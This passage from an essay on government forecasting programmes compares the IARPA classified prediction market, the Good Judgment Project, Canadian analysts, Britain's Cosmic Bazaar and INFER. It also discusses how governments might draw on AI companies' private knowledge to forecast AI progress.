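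The rule averaged each person's daily Brier scores for as long as a question stayed open. Suppose a question lasts two days, and the event has a 50% chance of happening on the first day and no chance on the second. If it happens, the question closes, and the first day's error is the whole score. If it doesn't, everybody says 0% on the second day, and the first day's error counts only half. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by saying 67% on the first day, although the true probability is 50%. The classified market's traders had no such incentive, so the two groups had reason to give slightly different forecasts even when they held the same beliefs.

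The fairest way to test the value of secret information is to compare two groups that use the same method. The Good Judgment Project also ran a prediction market, which performed about as well as the classified one, according to technicalities and colleagues. According to a quotation in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project beat the classified market by 25% or 30%, about the same margin by which superforecasters beat the project's own market. This also suggests that the two markets were about equally accurate. The project's advantage over the intelligence staff thus came mostly from its formula, and access to secrets gave the staff no visible advantage over volunteers.

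There are several possible reasons. The questions were mostly about events that newspapers report, and much of the evidence about them is public. A commenter on the review, who had co-written a Perry World House paper on forecasting, noted that an expert on the Horn of Africa could have been betting on the price of the rouble. If such bets were common, few traders on any question would have held a relevant secret. The same commenter cited experiments in which people gave information more weight because it was secret. Classified markets also have few traders, so prices may be slow to reflect what traders know. Nobody has separated these explanations, partly because much of the data remains classified.

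### The Canadian analysts

Canadian intelligence analysts have been better calibrated than either American source. Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports in which analysts had used numerical probabilities. The probabilities typically differed from the observed frequencies by about 13 points. The analysts were underconfident, whereas the American forecasts were overconfident. They might give 75% to events that happened 90% of the time.

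The analysts were more underconfident on questions that mattered more for policy. Mandel suspects that analysts hedge when many people will hold them to account. Company lawyers often hedge in the same way when asked to approve a forecast date. Once someone has measured the underconfidence, officials can easily correct for it, for example by reading 75% as 90%.

The two records show that an agency can attach numbers to its judgements and check them, but not that Canadians forecast better. Mandel and Barnes had no outside group to compare with the Canadian analysts, whose forecasts may also have been easier than the American ones.

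Few agencies score their forecasts. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, found that US intelligence agencies did not systematically score their estimates, so nobody could tell whether criticism of their accuracy was fair. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, had found that many intelligence staff resisted scoring and preferred to have colleagues review each other's reasoning.

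### Cosmic Bazaar and INFER

Britain launched its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. In the first year, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). They included diplomats, police officers and spies, and about 200 people took part regularly. Questions ranged from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to the extent of Arctic sea ice. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes a site that has 30 to 40 live questions at a time, allows users to rely only on public information, and ranks them by accuracy.

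Because forecasts on Cosmic Bazaar must rely on public information, the platform can admit allies and forecasts can move freely between departments. The rule also means that the platform tests officials' judgement, and an intelligence officer who knows something secret and decisive about Taiwan can't use it in a forecast.

INFER, the American counterpart to Cosmic Bazaar, was a public platform whose forecasts were meant for US officials. In February 2023 the two programmes agreed to ask their forecasters the same science and technology questions, covering biofuels, the future of the internet and artificial intelligence, and to compare the answers. Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 members by then. INFER (2023) called the programmes the largest ongoing forecasting efforts supporting the two governments.

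This is the closest either government's crowd platform is known to have come to a joint forecast of AI. When the joint questions closed in January 2024, the people at the top of INFER's table for them had each answered at most six, spread over three subjects, which is far too few to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. INFER does not appear to have published a comparison of the two crowds. The questions could not have drawn on AI companies' secrets, because the British forecasters could use only public information.

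The research organisation RAND later took over INFER and now hosts it as part of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In August 2024, Britain's Cabinet Office (2024) invited suppliers to discuss a ready-made platform for combining numerical forecasts on "high priority questions". The notice did not name Cosmic Bazaar, and it is unclear whether the new platform would replace it.

### Who used the forecasts

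Supporters of these platforms cite their accuracy, their size or the fact that they exist. There is much less evidence that a forecast reached a report, let alone changed a decision.

| Platform | What supporters say | Use on record |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Community Prediction Market | More accurate than written reports | 10 to 20 finished reports cited it in ten years, by one person's estimate |
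| Good Judgment Project | About a third more accurate than the classified market | The agencies circulated its training course to analysts, but no known report used its forecasts |
| Cosmic Bazaar | A success that shows governments can adopt the method | Officials from 41 departments have taken part, with no decision made public |
| INFER | One of the two largest efforts of its kind | Joint questions with Cosmic Bazaar, with no decision made public |

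Someone who knew the programme from inside put the classified market's output at one or two reports a year, after a decade of work on the system. A secret decision may still have relied on a secret forecast.

To find out why, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had worked on national security, half of them for twelve years or more. They ranged from regional analysts to a National Security Advisor, and all knew the market or the Good Judgment Project. The researchers promised anonymity and randomly changed some interviewees' pronouns to make them harder to identify.

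Fifteen of the 25 interviewees mentioned bureaucratic obstacles. No office was responsible for introducing new methods across the agencies, and analysts gained nothing by citing the prediction market. Some stood to lose by it, because the market gave junior and senior analysts' opinions equal weight and recorded who had been wrong. One interviewee thought that middle managers would be "very apprehensive" about such a record. Similarly, managers at Google who accepted that a market would be more accurate still had little reason to use it.

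Fourteen people described a lack of interest among decision-makers. One argued that most important choices do not depend on whether an event has a 20% or 40% chance of happening. Another called the forecasts "interesting, but not immediately relevant", something busy officials intend to read but never do. Twelve said that analysts and officials did not know how accurate the forecasts were. One former analyst had assumed that the market's users were bored colleagues without a proper job.

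Only two interviewees blamed difficult software, and only two said that people distrusted a number without a visible method. These counts are rough evidence of why people ignored the old programme, because Samotin and colleagues mostly took them from answers to a question about how to make future programmes permanent. They also found many of their interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, so the sample probably has a higher proportion of enthusiasts than the agencies do.

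The researchers asked officials what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report. Officials wanted to know how the method worked, who had taken part and what they knew about the subject. Some wanted the crowd's past record, and others wanted the evidence behind the number. The classified market did not systematically collect forecasters' reasons. Several of these requests would be hard to meet in a confidential survey of AI insiders, because saying who took part can expose them and the evidence may belong to their employer.

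Fifteen of the 25 interviewees would have required analysts to cite the relevant crowd forecast and explain any disagreement with it, but others feared that analysts would treat this as a formality. Interviewees agreed more widely that a programme needs a senior supporter with a budget. One thought that putting a few crowd forecasts into the President's daily intelligence briefing would make other offices want the same. Another advised supporters to collect stories of accurate forecasts that had changed a high-level decision, which suggests that supporters had few such stories.

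Of the 18 interviewees who gave a view on secrecy, nine wanted only an unclassified platform, six wanted one of each kind, and three wanted only a classified one. One interviewee thought a classified crowd of forecasters could be too narrow in its outlook. Those who preferred secrecy worried about leaks.

### When companies hold the secrets

The US agencies owned the secrets, employed the traders and wanted the forecasts, so nobody had to break a duty to take part. With AI, companies own the secrets and governments want the forecasts. If a ministry copied the US agencies' classified market, most of the traders would know only what the companies had published.

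The exceptions would be the few officials who test unreleased models or read confidential filings. With so few traders, a jump in the market price could reveal who had traded and which company's filing they had just read. A survey that weights each answer by the person's track record would suit them better, and this method beat the classified market. The organiser would still have to keep the combined forecast from anyone not entitled to the companies' information.

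Engineers at AI companies would bring better knowledge, but a government would need their employers' consent or a law that overrides their contracts. It could instead follow Britain and ask for judgements based only on public information. This would make it safer for engineers to take part, although those who have seen a test result could not ignore it when estimating when a model will pass that test.

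The near-tie between the classified market and the volunteers' market is a poor guide to how much AI companies' secrets would help forecasters. An intercepted message may reveal a foreign leader's plans, but the leader can still change them. An unreleased model's score already exists, and often the only open question is when the public will see it. News of o3's FrontierMath score, for example, made the AI Digest survey's forecasts much more accurate. The intelligence record is more relevant to questions such as how AI will affect employment by 2030. The answer depends on many people outside the AI companies, so an engineer at one of them knows little more about it than a careful reader of the news.

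IARPA's market had nobody whose job was to act on its forecasts, and its accuracy did not make up for that. The EU's plan for pooled company forecasts faces much the same problem. The AI Office would collect the answers, but someone must also have the job of acting on them.

Officials can address the complaint that 20% and 40% lead to the same decision by working out, before anyone forecasts, the probability at which their decision would change. Suppose that replacing a network's encryption two years early would cost $200 million, and that an AI system breaking the old encryption in those two years would cost $1 billion. Replacing it early pays if the chance of a break is above 20%. A forecast that moves from 10% to 30% should change the decision, but a move from 40% to 60% should not. Officials can then ask insiders only whether they think the chance is above or below 20%. Insiders would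 disclose less this way than by giving and defending an exact probability.
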